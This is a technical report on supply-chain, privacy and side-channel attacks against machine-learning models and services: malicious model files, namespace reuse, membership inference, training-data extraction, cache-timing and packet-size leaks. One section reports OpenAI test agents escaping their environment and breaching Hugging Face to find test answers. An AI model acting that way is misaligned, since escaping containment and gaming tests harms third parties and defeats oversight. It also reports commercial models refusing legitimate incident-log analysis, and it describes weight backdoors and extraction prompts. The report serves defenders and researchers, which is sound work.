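The researchers also asked the 53 users in their survey to rate, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running four short programs.

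| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about malicious code, off | Worried about malicious code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras safe mode | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch "weights only" | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

PyTorch's "weights only" setting accepts little besides numbers, so it gives an attacker fewer options than Keras's safe mode does. The respondents nevertheless felt more comfortable with safe mode. They may have found the name reassuring, or disliked having to get the rest of the PyTorch model from somewhere else.

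### Taking over a publisher's name

Software usually finds a model on Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name, as in Author/ModelName. If the publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the old name and upload a different model at the same address, as SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains. Programs that still refer to that address will download the new file. The attack resembles buying an expired web domain to poison a dataset, except that the name's new owner can also run code on the customer's computer.

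Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, described this in 2025 in *Model Namespace Reuse*. The problem also affects models that have moved to a new owner. Hugging Face normally redirects requests from the old address to the new one, but the redirect can stop working once someone else registers the old name and creates a model there.

The researchers showed that the attack worked against Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services that let customers run models from a catalogue. OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that the researchers gained access to the underlying cloud infrastructure in both cases, and that thousands of open-source projects were also vulnerable. A customer of either company could have picked a model from the company's own catalogue without knowing that the file came from an abandoned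 account.

The attacker needs only a free account and a list of deleted names that other software still uses. A developer can also prevent the attack with little effort, by specifying the exact version of a model by its hash or keeping a copy on the company's own servers. The software then won't accept a different file, but it also won't receive the publisher's corrections until someone checks and approves the new version.

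### When the host opens the file

Hubs and hosting companies also run the models that people upload, so a malicious file can attack the host and, through it, other customers. To test this, the cloud-security company Wiz uploaded a pickle-based model to Hugging Face in 2024 and ran it through the hub's online service. The model's code ran on Hugging Face's servers, where the researchers obtained credentials that could have given them access to other customers' models and data.

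Wiz also uploaded a malicious model to Replicate, a company that runs customers' models for a fee. Wiz's researchers used the model to reach a queue that held requests from several customers. An attacker with the same access could have read other customers' prompts and changed the answers they received. Hugging Face and Replicate fixed the weaknesses after Wiz reported them.

Running customers' code is a large part of what a host sells, so it can't refuse every upload that contains code. It has to assume that some uploads are malicious and isolate all of them from shared queues, credentials and other customers' files. The simplest way would be to give every customer a separate machine, but expensive chips would then sit idle whenever a customer had no requests.

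### The breach of July 2026

Two years later, a malicious dataset let attackers into Hugging Face itself. The attackers were AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. They escaped from the test environment and went to Hugging Face, apparently looking for a way to pass the test. They used the dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, then stole credentials and moved into several internal clusters. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* dates the campaign to 9 to 13 July, including about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems.

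Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. At that point the company didn't know whose AI was responsible and was still working out whether the attack had affected customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reported that the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets. The datasets' names and files suggested a connection with cybersecurity tests and their solutions. The agents also read records about searches of the hub's datasets.

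Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, the small applications that users host there. It also checked its own software packages and found them clean. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no sign of changes in the records and machines Hugging Face examined doesn't prove that the agents never had the ability to make any. A customer who had saved a model's hash before July could compare it with the current file's hash instead of relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

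Hugging Face closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on what can run in its clusters. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company changed its alarms so that serious ones now reach staff within minutes on any day. It advised users to replace their access tokens.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial hosted models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face now advises others to have such a model ready before they need it.

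SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the agents used known methods at a new speed, and that the old advice to isolate anything that executes code still applies. *Models Are Codes* supports this, having found malicious dataset scripts on Hugging Face two years earlier, at a higher rate than malicious models.

### What the defences can do

#### Files that contain only numbers

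Safetensors is a format that stores a model's weights along with their names, sizes and number types. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and doesn't call any function named in the file. This removes the main danger of pickle, and for most customers it is the best protection available. Users lose little by choosing safetensors when the model has a standard design, because they already have the code for that design.

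A model with an unusual design needs extra code, and a customer who downloads that code from the model's uploader again risks running something malicious. The software that reads a model's settings can also have flaws. Unit 42 found such flaws in model libraries from NVIDIA and Salesforce, both rated high severity and since fixed. Converting old models has risks too. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer found a way to impersonate the bot that converted models on Hugging Face to safetensors. An attacker could have exploited users' trust in the bot to propose changes to other people's models.

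#### Scanners

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for free with its own tools and those of outside companies, but the scans miss many attacks. Of the 41 malicious models in Ali and Case's main study, Hugging Face had fully flagged 6 and partly flagged 1 by the time they checked. Many of the others were designed to avoid detection, so this is a harsh test, though a real attacker would also try to evade the scans.

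Most scanners check model files against a list of dangerous functions. An attacker can evade them by using a function that isn't on the list, or by compressing the file in a way the scanner can't open. PickleBall instead works out which functions each library needs to load its models and blocks all others. Ali and Case compared several tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged or blocked |
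|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of dangerous functions and operations | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| PickleScan | List of dangerous functions | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Rules for dangerous functions and known flaws | 82 | 91 |
| PickleBall | List of permitted functions | 84 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches it | 47 | 0 |

PickleBall caught every malicious model, but a company using it would have been unable to use a fifth of the harmless ones. ModelShield looks weak here partly because 23 of the models it missed ran but only did harmless things, such as printing a message. It missed others because the test computer lacked the right software or because the attack was written for Windows. Ali and Case developed ModelShield, so an independent test would be useful.

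Hugging Face's safety labels can be misleading. The researchers who found the flaws in Keras and Skops uploaded their attacks to the hub, with its permission, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners could read the format. It labelled a Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe". JFrog, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses, says its tool removes 96% of the false positives from the hub's other scanners, but it was one of the scanners that flagged the harmless Keras model.

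A warning doesn't always lead to removal. In September 2026, 29 of the 41 models were still on the hub. One of them, which Hugging Face's scanners had already flagged, was real malware that collected information about the computer it ran on and sent it to an outside server. Leaving such files online helps researchers who study them, but everyone else has to notice the warning.

#### Signatures

A digital signature would stop someone who takes over an abandoned name, because the new owner wouldn't have the old publisher's signing key. This protection works only if customers already know which key to expect. If their software accepts whatever key appears on the model's page, the attacker can sign the malicious file with a new key. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that it contains an attack.

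#### Loading in isolation

A customer can open a model inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with no access to passwords, private files or the internet. This limits the damage even if every scanner has missed the attack. A sandbox is less reliable for deciding whether a file is safe, because the attack may wait for a certain date or input, or need a program that the sandbox lacks. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and an attacker can easily write code that waits longer.

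The hospital would do better to keep its name-stripping model permanently on an isolated machine, connected only to receive notes and return cleaned text. Malicious code could still read the notes, but it could not easily send them anywhere else. Staff would have to install updates by hand, but this is little extra work for a small model that seldom changes.

### Why a backdoor passes all these checks

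Defenses that look for malicious code or limit what it can do do not stop a backdoor stored in a model's weights, such as the kind described in *BadNets*. The backdoored weights look like any other numbers, and safetensors preserves them exactly. A scanner that searches for dangerous functions finds none, and a valid signature shows only that the publisher released those weights.

Running the model in a sandbox doesn't help much either, because a backdoored model and a clean one both read an input, do the same amount of multiplication and produce an output. Suppose someone had trained the name-stripping model to leave patients' names in place whenever a note mentioned a particular street. ModelShield would have no forbidden file access or suspicious connection to record, and the hospital's own software would then send the names to the provider. To catch this, the hospital would have to check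 the model's output, for instance by searching it for names from the patient register before sending it.

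## What a trained model reveals about its customers' data

A model that works properly and contains no malicious code can still reveal its training data. The hospital's provider fine-tuned a model on several thousand old triage notes, and anyone who can message the triage assistant, including patients, can query that model. Attackers may try membership inference, to find out whether a person's record they already have was in the training set, or training-data extraction, to make the model write out records they don't have. Messages that people type into the assistant can also leak, but by other routes.

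### Why membership alone can be a disclosure

Suppose the hospital trains a second model to recommend doses of an HIV drug, using only the records of its HIV patients. A man's employer has the results of his medical examination, which include his age, weight and blood counts but don't mention HIV. If the employer can determine that the man's record was in the training set, it learns that he has HIV. Finding that someone's record was in the triage notes would reveal only that they had visited this emergency department, but even that could endanger a person hiding from a violent partner.

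*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes the harm of membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model shows that a gene raises the risk of a disease, anyone can apply that finding to a stranger whose record was never in the data, and any useful model allows this. Membership inference concerns the extra risk people take by letting someone train on their records.

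### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues attacked models that they had trained through Google's and Amazon's services. Both services returned a probability for each possible answer. Models often give more confident answers for records from their training set than for new ones. The attacker can't study this difference on the target model, because the attacker doesn't know which records it trained on. The attack therefore uses imitations, called shadow models:

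1. The attacker collects records similar to the target's training data and splits them into two halves.
2. The attacker uploads one half to the same service, which trains a shadow model on it. The attacker repeats this with other splits to get more shadow models.
3. The attacker sends both halves to each shadow model and labels the outputs "in" for records it trained on and "out" for the rest.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs.
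5. The attacker sends the record in question to the target model and runs the classifier on the target's output.

The attacker queries the target only once per record tested, so a limit on queries offers little protection. An attacker with no similar records can make some up by starting with a random record and keeping any change that makes the target more confident. This took the researchers 156 queries per record on average, or about 4.7 million for 30,000 records, which would cost about $470 at Amazon's price per prediction.

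### The purchase and hospital data

The purchase data listed which of 600 products each of 197,324 shoppers had bought, and the models sorted shoppers into types. The hospital data came from 67,330 inpatient stays in Texas, and the model predicted which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. Each target model trained on 10,000 records.

The table shows results for models that Google's service trained. Precision is the share of records labelled "in" that were in the training set. Half the test records came from the training set, so guessing would give 50% precision.

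| Task | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Texas hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

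The attack on the 100-class purchase model identified 99.4% of the records used to train it. The hospital model leaked less on average, but for more than 20 of the 100 procedures, over 85% of the records the attack flagged as training data had been used in training.

Overfitting explains much of the pattern. An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training records, so its accuracy drops on new ones. Among the purchase models, the attack was more successful when this drop was larger. The number of classes also matters, because a longer list of probabilities gives the attacker more information. Overfitting isn't the only cause, though. One Amazon model's accuracy dropped from 100% to 50.4%, a larger drop than Google's, yet the attack's median precision across classes was 84% on that model and 94% on Google's.

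These precision figures would be lower in most real attacks, because members are usually a minority. The published figures imply that the attack on the 100-class purchase model wrongly labelled about 7% of non-members as members. An attacker who tested all 197,324 shoppers, of whom 10,000 were members, would correctly identify about 9,900 members but also mislabel about 12,900 non-members, so precision would fall from 93.5% to 43%.

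The researchers tried several defences on a neural network that they trained on the hospital data themselves. Returning only the predicted procedure, without probabilities, reduced the attack's accuracy from 83% to 73%. Regularisation, which discourages large weights during training, reduced it to 66% and raised the model's own accuracy from 55% to 56%. Regularisation five times as strong reduced the attack's accuracy to 52%, close to guessing, but the model's accuracy fell to 35%. Moderate regularisation is therefore worth using even without the privacy benefit, but customers of these services had little or no control over it.

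### Training code that hides records in the model

Malicious training code can leak a customer's data even if the customer runs it on its own machines with no internet connection. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, showed that a provider's code can hide the data in the finished model.

The simplest method hides data in the last digits of the model's weights. Changing a weight from 0.7316482 to 0.7319053 usually doesn't make a model work any worse, so the code can overwrite the final digits with pieces of the customer's records. In one experiment, a text classifier had 2.6 million weights of 32 bits each. The code overwrote 22 bits of each weight, about 57 million bits in total, which was enough to store 70% of the training documents in compressed form. The classifier's accuracy on new documents stayed at 80.6%.

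The records can only be read from the model's weights, so the provider has to wait until the customer publishes the model or hands over the file. The code encrypts the records before storing them in the weights, so a stranger who downloaded the published model would find only what looked like random digits, unless they also had the code and found the key in it.

Another method works even if the provider can only query the model and gets one word back per query. *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes it for a model that classifies faces as male or female. The training code adds meaningless images to the training data and encodes real photographs in their labels. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 11 on a scale from 0 to 15 is 1011 in binary, which the code could record by labelling four of these images male, female,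 male, male. The model memorises the labels during training. The provider later generates the same four images, sends them to the model and reads the pixel's brightness from its answers.

Recovering a photograph of 50 by 50 pixels takes 10,000 queries, which would have cost $1 at Amazon's price. Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces this way, while the model's accuracy on its real task fell only from 97.4% to 96.9%. *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019) describes a follow-up in which a model is trained so that a substantial part of the records it learned from can be identified.

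The customer can defeat the first method by replacing the last digits of every weight with random ones, without losing accuracy. The second method leaves the weights looking normal, but it needed three times as many fake images as real ones to hide the 17 faces. A customer who counted the training examples, or noticed that training took four times as long as it should, would have reason to suspect the attack. Song and colleagues advise customers to demand the code and understand what it does. They also warn that an inspection may miss the attack, because adding altered images and extra terms to training is normal practice.

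A provider that already holds the hospital's triage notes does not need these techniques. They threaten customers who kept their data private but trusted someone else's software.

### Training text recovered from ChatGPT

Language models can memorise text even when nobody intends it. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that models memorised rare details unrelated to their task while their predictions on new text were still improving. A model can therefore memorise someone's phone number even if the developer stops training before it overfits. The paper proposes a test in which the developer plants random sequences in the training data and measures how much more probable the finished model rates them than similar sequences that were left out.

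*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known extraction attack on a commercial model. The researchers asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After several hundred repetitions, the model often began producing other text, some of it word for word from its training data. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. The passages included personal details about dozens of people.

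OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. This method missed any memorised text outside that collection, so their count was probably too low.

With ordinary prompts, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output matched text from the web, compared with 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the same chat training. Prompting ChatGPT to repeat a word raised its rate about 150-fold, so chat training had made the memorised text harder to extract without removing it.

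On 30 August 2023, the researchers told OpenAI about the attack, and they waited 90 days before publishing it. ChatGPT then began to block requests to repeat a word forever. This stopped the published attack but didn't delete anything from the model's weights. The researchers hadn't managed to reproduce the attack on any other commercial model. Most of the recovered text was already on public websites, but the same weakness would do more harm in a model fine-tuned on private notes.

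### Is one document in the pre-training data?

Membership inference works much less well on the huge datasets used for pre-training. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested attacks on models with 160 million to 12 billion weights and found that most barely beat guessing. A model is trained on each document only a few times, among a vast number of others, so any one document has little effect on the model. Membership is also hard to define for text, since a "new" news article may share many sentences with one in the training set.

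Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but they often used documents written after the model's training as non-members. An attack could therefore succeed by recognising recent text, without detecting membership.

The attacks that Duan and colleagues tested might simply have been too weak. A stronger one is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, from 2022. Some sentences are easy for any model to predict, so a low prediction error proves little by itself. LiRA trains many shadow models, some with the document and some without, and calculates

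Λ = p(s | document in) / p(s | document out)

Here s is the target model's error on the document, and each p measures how common that error is among one group of shadow models. Suppose the target's error is 2.1, while shadow models typically have an error of about 2.0 if they trained on the document and 2.6 if they did not. Then Λ is above 1, which suggests that the target trained on the document.

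The attack is expensive. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that it relies on training hundreds of shadow models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well it works in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 models with up to 1 billion weights, and used 128 shadow models in most of their attacks. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so 128 shadow models of the same kind would cost about $10 billion.

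Even so, LiRA was only moderately successful. The researchers measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. When the model saw each document once, as in normal training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every size of model and was 0.553 for the largest.

*Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that an attack using only the model's text output does about as well as attacks that use its log-probabilities, so a provider can't rely on hiding them. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the strength of another attack, LiRA. Its precision fell substantially when training-set members were rare and developers had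 taken standard steps against overfitting, which did not reduce accuracy.

*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that membership inference works on language models when it tests a collection of documents together, because weak evidence adds up. If an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single documents, and its errors are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging the scores of 100 documents raises the AUC to about 0.90. A publisher could use this to check whether a developer trained on its archive, but someone with a single page would learn almost nothing.

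Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the risk of membership inference and the risk of extraction. A low risk of membership inference therefore doesn't rule out extraction, and a provider has to test for each separately. Of the 1,000 documents the researchers ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. But they estimated that it would take more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of making the model reproduce even the most exposed of these.

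### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed

Fine-tuning differs from pre-training in ways that help the attacker. A customer usually has only a few thousand examples, and the provider may train on them several times. Hayes and colleagues found that repetition increased the risk, even when the total amount of training stayed the same.

| Model size | Training | AUC of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million weights | Whole dataset, once | 0.620 |
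| 44 million weights | Half the dataset, twice | 0.744 |
| 140 million weights | Whole dataset, after the first of ten passes | 0.573 |
| 140 million weights | Whole dataset, after the tenth pass | 0.797 |

A small dataset was not more exposed if the model saw it only once. In single-pass tests with between 50,000 and 10 million documents, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about 1 million and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. Repetition is probably the greater danger, and small datasets are more likely to be repeated because one pass may teach the model too little. Models also leaked more about documents they had seen late in training, and fine-tuning is the last stage of training.

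Shadow models are also far cheaper to make when the target is a fine-tuned model, because the attacker can start from the same pretrained model. Suppose the hospital's data is 5,000 notes of 400 tokens each, and the provider trains on them three times. At an assumed $8 per million training tokens, each shadow model would cost $48, and a set of 128 would cost about $6,100. The attacker would also need several thousand similar triage notes, which may be harder to get than the money.

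Hayes and colleagues repeated data in pre-training and did not test fine-tuned models, so their figures don't show how much the triage assistant would leak. But the figures are a good reason for the hospital to remove duplicate notes and to ask for no more training passes than the assistant needs.

### Differential privacy

The defences described so far make particular attacks harder. Differential privacy limits every attack that works from the finished model, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that D contains one extra record. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible models,

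Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

One extra record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Whatever method the attacker uses, some possible models will lead the attacker to answer "member". Let S be the set of those models. If the record was in the data, the attacker is right with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the true positive rate. If it was not, the attacker is wrong with probability Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false positive rate. Substituting these into the definition gives

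true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker who mistakes 1% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members, since e is about 2.718. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows.

| ε (with δ = 0) | Most members an attacker can identify at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% |
| 5 | The formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit |

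The same guarantee limits what the man's employer could learn about his HIV status. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that he was in the training set by at most e^ε. If the employer first puts the chance at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. With ε = 1, they can rise to at most 2.718 to 9, a probability of 23%.

#### How developers train with it

The usual method changes each training step by clipping gradients and adding noise, as *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) summarises it. A gradient is the adjustment to the weights computed from a record. The training program shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, to limit each record's influence, and then adds random noise to the total. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so more passes through the data require a larger ε or more noise.

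The guarantee covers one record, and a patient may have several. If a patient has five triage notes and ε is 1 for each, the guarantee for all five is only ε = 5, which the table shows is nearly useless at a 1% false positive rate. To protect the patient better, the hospital would have to treat each patient's notes as a single record, which requires more noise.

#### Accuracy and current use

Noise makes models less accurate. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its accuracy was about 98% without privacy, 97% with ε = 8, 95% with ε = 2 and 90% with ε = 0.5. Accuracy fell more on a harder task, classifying photographs of objects, from about 80% to 73% even with ε = 8. At ε = 8, the formula sets no limit on an attacker who accepts 1% false positives. In practice such models may resist known attacks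 much better than the formula guarantees, but the customer would be relying on experiments rather than a guarantee.

Google uses differentially private training for word predictions in its phone keyboard, Gboard. In September 2025 it released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights trained this way from the start, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google said VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. That is a large loss of performance for a general-purpose chatbot, and membership inference is already weakest against pre-training data.

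Fine-tuning looks like a better use for differential privacy, because the private dataset is more exposed and the model has already learned its general abilities from other text. Waheed and colleagues ran differentially private training on a language model with 3 billion weights, so a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model could do the same. A hospital that uses a fine-tuning API can do so only if the provider offers it, because the provider controls the training code. Differential privacy also doesn't hide the hospital's notes from the provider, which receives them before training starts.

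## Prompts exposed to other customers, to the network and to the provider

Prompts sent to a hosted model can leak even if the model never trains on them. For example, when a patient describes her symptoms to a hospital's triage assistant, her message crosses the network to a server that other customers are using at the same time. Another customer may learn something about the message from how fast the server responds. Someone watching the network can learn more from the sizes of the encrypted packets, and the provider can normally read the whole message.

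### Why a repeated prompt gets a faster answer

Before a language model writes a response, it processes the prompt. For each token, it computes lists of numbers, called keys and values, that it uses to process later tokens. In nearly all chat models, these numbers depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it. If two prompts open with the same 2,000 tokens, the server can therefore store the numbers from the first prompt and reuse them for the second, which is called prompt caching. Every request to the hospital's assistant opens with the same system prompt, so caching makes the assistant faster and saves the provider computing time.

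*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how common serving software finds the stored work. It cuts the prompt into blocks and gives each block a label, using a hash function H:

h_0 = H(block 0), h_j = H(h_{j−1}, block j)

Each label depends on all the text up to that point, so a new prompt can match a stored one only from the first token onwards, and the match ends at the first block that differs. The label doesn't include which customer sent the text, so unless the provider adds that information, one customer's prompt can speed up the processing of another's.

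An attacker can use this to check a guess. Suppose someone has what looks like a leaked copy of the hospital's system prompt. They send it to the same provider, ask for a one-token answer and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening, so the copy is probably genuine.

### The audit of 17 providers

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 commercial providers for this leak in September and October 2024. They controlled both the "victim" and the "attacker" accounts. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times in case the provider spread requests over several servers. The attacker then sent a prompt that began with the first 95% of those letters. For comparison, the attacker also sent fresh random letters, which no cache could contain.

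A single fast reply proves little, because network delays and server load vary. The researchers therefore collected 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test:

D = the largest value, over all times t, of F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)

F_hit(t) is the share of possible cache hits answered within time t, F_miss(t) is the same share for fresh prompts, and D is the largest amount by which F_hit(t) exceeds F_miss(t) at any t. If 60% of possible hits but only 20% of fresh prompts are answered within 0.4 seconds, D is at least 0.4. With 250 timings of each kind, the probability of a gap of D or more by chance is roughly e^(−250D²), or about 4 in a billion billion when D is 0.4. The researchers ran tests costing at most $8.44 each and reported caching only when this probability was below one in 100 million. They lowered that limit further when they ran several tests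 on one service.

A timing test detected caching at 8 providers. At 7 of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), at least one model shared its cache among all users. OpenAI shared the cache of an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for searching, but separated the cache of its chat model by organisation. Anthropic, the eighth, also separated its cache by organisation. The test missed caching at DeepSeek, which openly offered it, so the true number of providers with caches was higher. DeepSeek's own cache reports showed that it kept users separate.

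Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model.

### How intermediaries reopened the leak

By 2026 the main weakness had moved to intermediaries. *CacheProbe* (2026) found no sharing between accounts in direct calls to Groq, Fireworks or OpenAI. It found sharing at all three in calls through the default mode of OpenRouter, a large intermediary, although only 4.8% of the cross-account requests to OpenAI showed it.

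This happens because intermediaries often send many customers' requests through one account with the provider. The provider separates its own customers correctly but treats all of an intermediary's customers as one. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling* that some intermediaries couldn't fix this by giving each customer a separate space. Anthropic separates caches by workspace and allows 100 workspaces per organisation, so on its direct API an intermediary with 101 customers has to put at least two in the same workspace.

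Sun and colleagues tested for leaks without timing anything, by reading the number of cached input tokens that providers now often report. They sent four requests in sequence. Customer A sent a long random text, B sent the same text, A repeated it, and B sent something unrelated. Through each of five open-source gateways with a shared OpenAI account, the counts were 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0. The second count shows the leak, because B got a cache hit on text that A had sent. The third confirms that the cache was working, and the fourth that B didn't get a hit on everything.

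On OpenRouter, they found such leaks for 12 of 28 popular closed models in the summer of 2026. One model showed no leak on the route they tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and they did not test the other 4. On one route, customer B could detect customer A's text in all five trials when both connected through OpenRouter's own provider account, and in none of five when each used its own provider key. The triage assistant runs through an intermediary, so the hospital should ask to use its own provider key.

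### From checking a guess to reading a prompt

Checking a guess at a stranger's prompt is much easier than reading the prompt. In principle, an attacker who knows the opening could try every possible next token, keep the one that produces a cache hit, and continue. Gu and colleagues couldn't get this to work on commercial services because they couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single wrong token invalidates every guess after it. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache and makes the second attempt fast even if the guess was wrong.

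*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) recovered prompts token by token, but under conditions that favoured the attacker. According to Gu and colleagues, the attack ran locally without network delays, used knowledge of what the prompts were like, and cleared the cache between measurements. It still needed more than 200 measurements per token.

Other customers' traffic makes it harder to tell from response times whether a prompt is cached. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured this effect on a live server running a model with 8 billion weights. Under ordinary traffic, ranking prompts by response time put a cached prompt ahead of an uncached one 65% of the time. With extra requests running, that figure fell as low as 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Small tests with different serving software were inconclusive,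 so the size of the drop may not carry over to other systems.

The 2026 work is more worrying because cached-token counts avoid the noise. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words of a secret they had planted. They also sent the same guesses after a second opening that the victim had never used, and compared the counts to cancel the effect of their own guesses. Each word came from a known list of four, so the eight words contained 16 bits of information (4⁸ = 65,536 possible secrets), slightly less than a single freely chosen token can contain.

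A patient's description of her symptoms in her own words is therefore fairly safe from this attack. The attacker would also need the exact text that precedes it, including the hospital's system prompt. A standard form with a few possible answers per line would be much easier to guess. Abu Bakar reports that an earlier study, InputSnatch, recovered 62% of inputs exactly in a medical test by first constructing likely candidates.

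#### What separate caches cost

Giving every customer a separate cache ends the leak between them. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) suggests that this slows responses more than Gu and colleagues expected. They reasoned that different customers seldom send prompts with the same long opening, but in one collection of chatbot conversations, 25% of the cached work was reusable between users and only 7% within one user's sessions. Full separation lengthened the wait for the first token by 2% to 9% for a model with 13 billion weights, and by 8% to 39% for one with 70 billion.

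The same study proposes sharing only text that software judges harmless, but a patient's privacy would then depend on the software judging correctly. It seems safer to share only the parts that are already public, such as the standard instructions of a popular coding tool, and keep everything after them separate. Sun and colleagues estimated that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

### Reading answers from packet sizes

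Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as the patient, or an employee of her internet provider, can't decrypt her conversation but can see the size of each packet. The usual encryption adds a fixed amount to a message's length, so the encrypted size reveals the original size. Chatbots also stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it.

Suppose the assistant writes "Chest pain can be serious." and each message contains all the text so far plus 100 bytes of other data. The messages are 105, 110, 114, 117, 125 and 126 bytes long. The observer can subtract 100 from the first size, and each size from the next, to learn that the tokens have 5, 5, 4, 3, 8 and 1 characters. The last token is almost certainly a punctuation mark, because a word's token normally includes the space before it.

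Many sentences fit any such list of lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, calculate that "She has a ____ and a ____", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, has nearly 800,000 grammatical completions. They trained a language model on GPT-4's answers to translate lists of lengths into likely text. Chatbot answers are predictable, especially in the first sentence, which helped a great deal. The model succeeded 55% of the time, against 5% for a version trained on ordinary web text.

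According to the study's summary, the attack reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. Those figures are for roughly the first sentence of each response, with perfect data. Results were lower for whole responses and for real network traffic.

| Test | Topic inferred | Text closely reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, opening segment, perfect data | 54.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4, whole answer, perfect data | 38.0% | 5.5% |
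| ChatGPT in a browser, opening segment, captured traffic | 38.2% | 15.6% |
| Microsoft Copilot in a browser, opening segment, captured traffic | 40.9% | 17.4% |
| OpenAI's API, opening segment, captured traffic | 17.7% | 5.1% |

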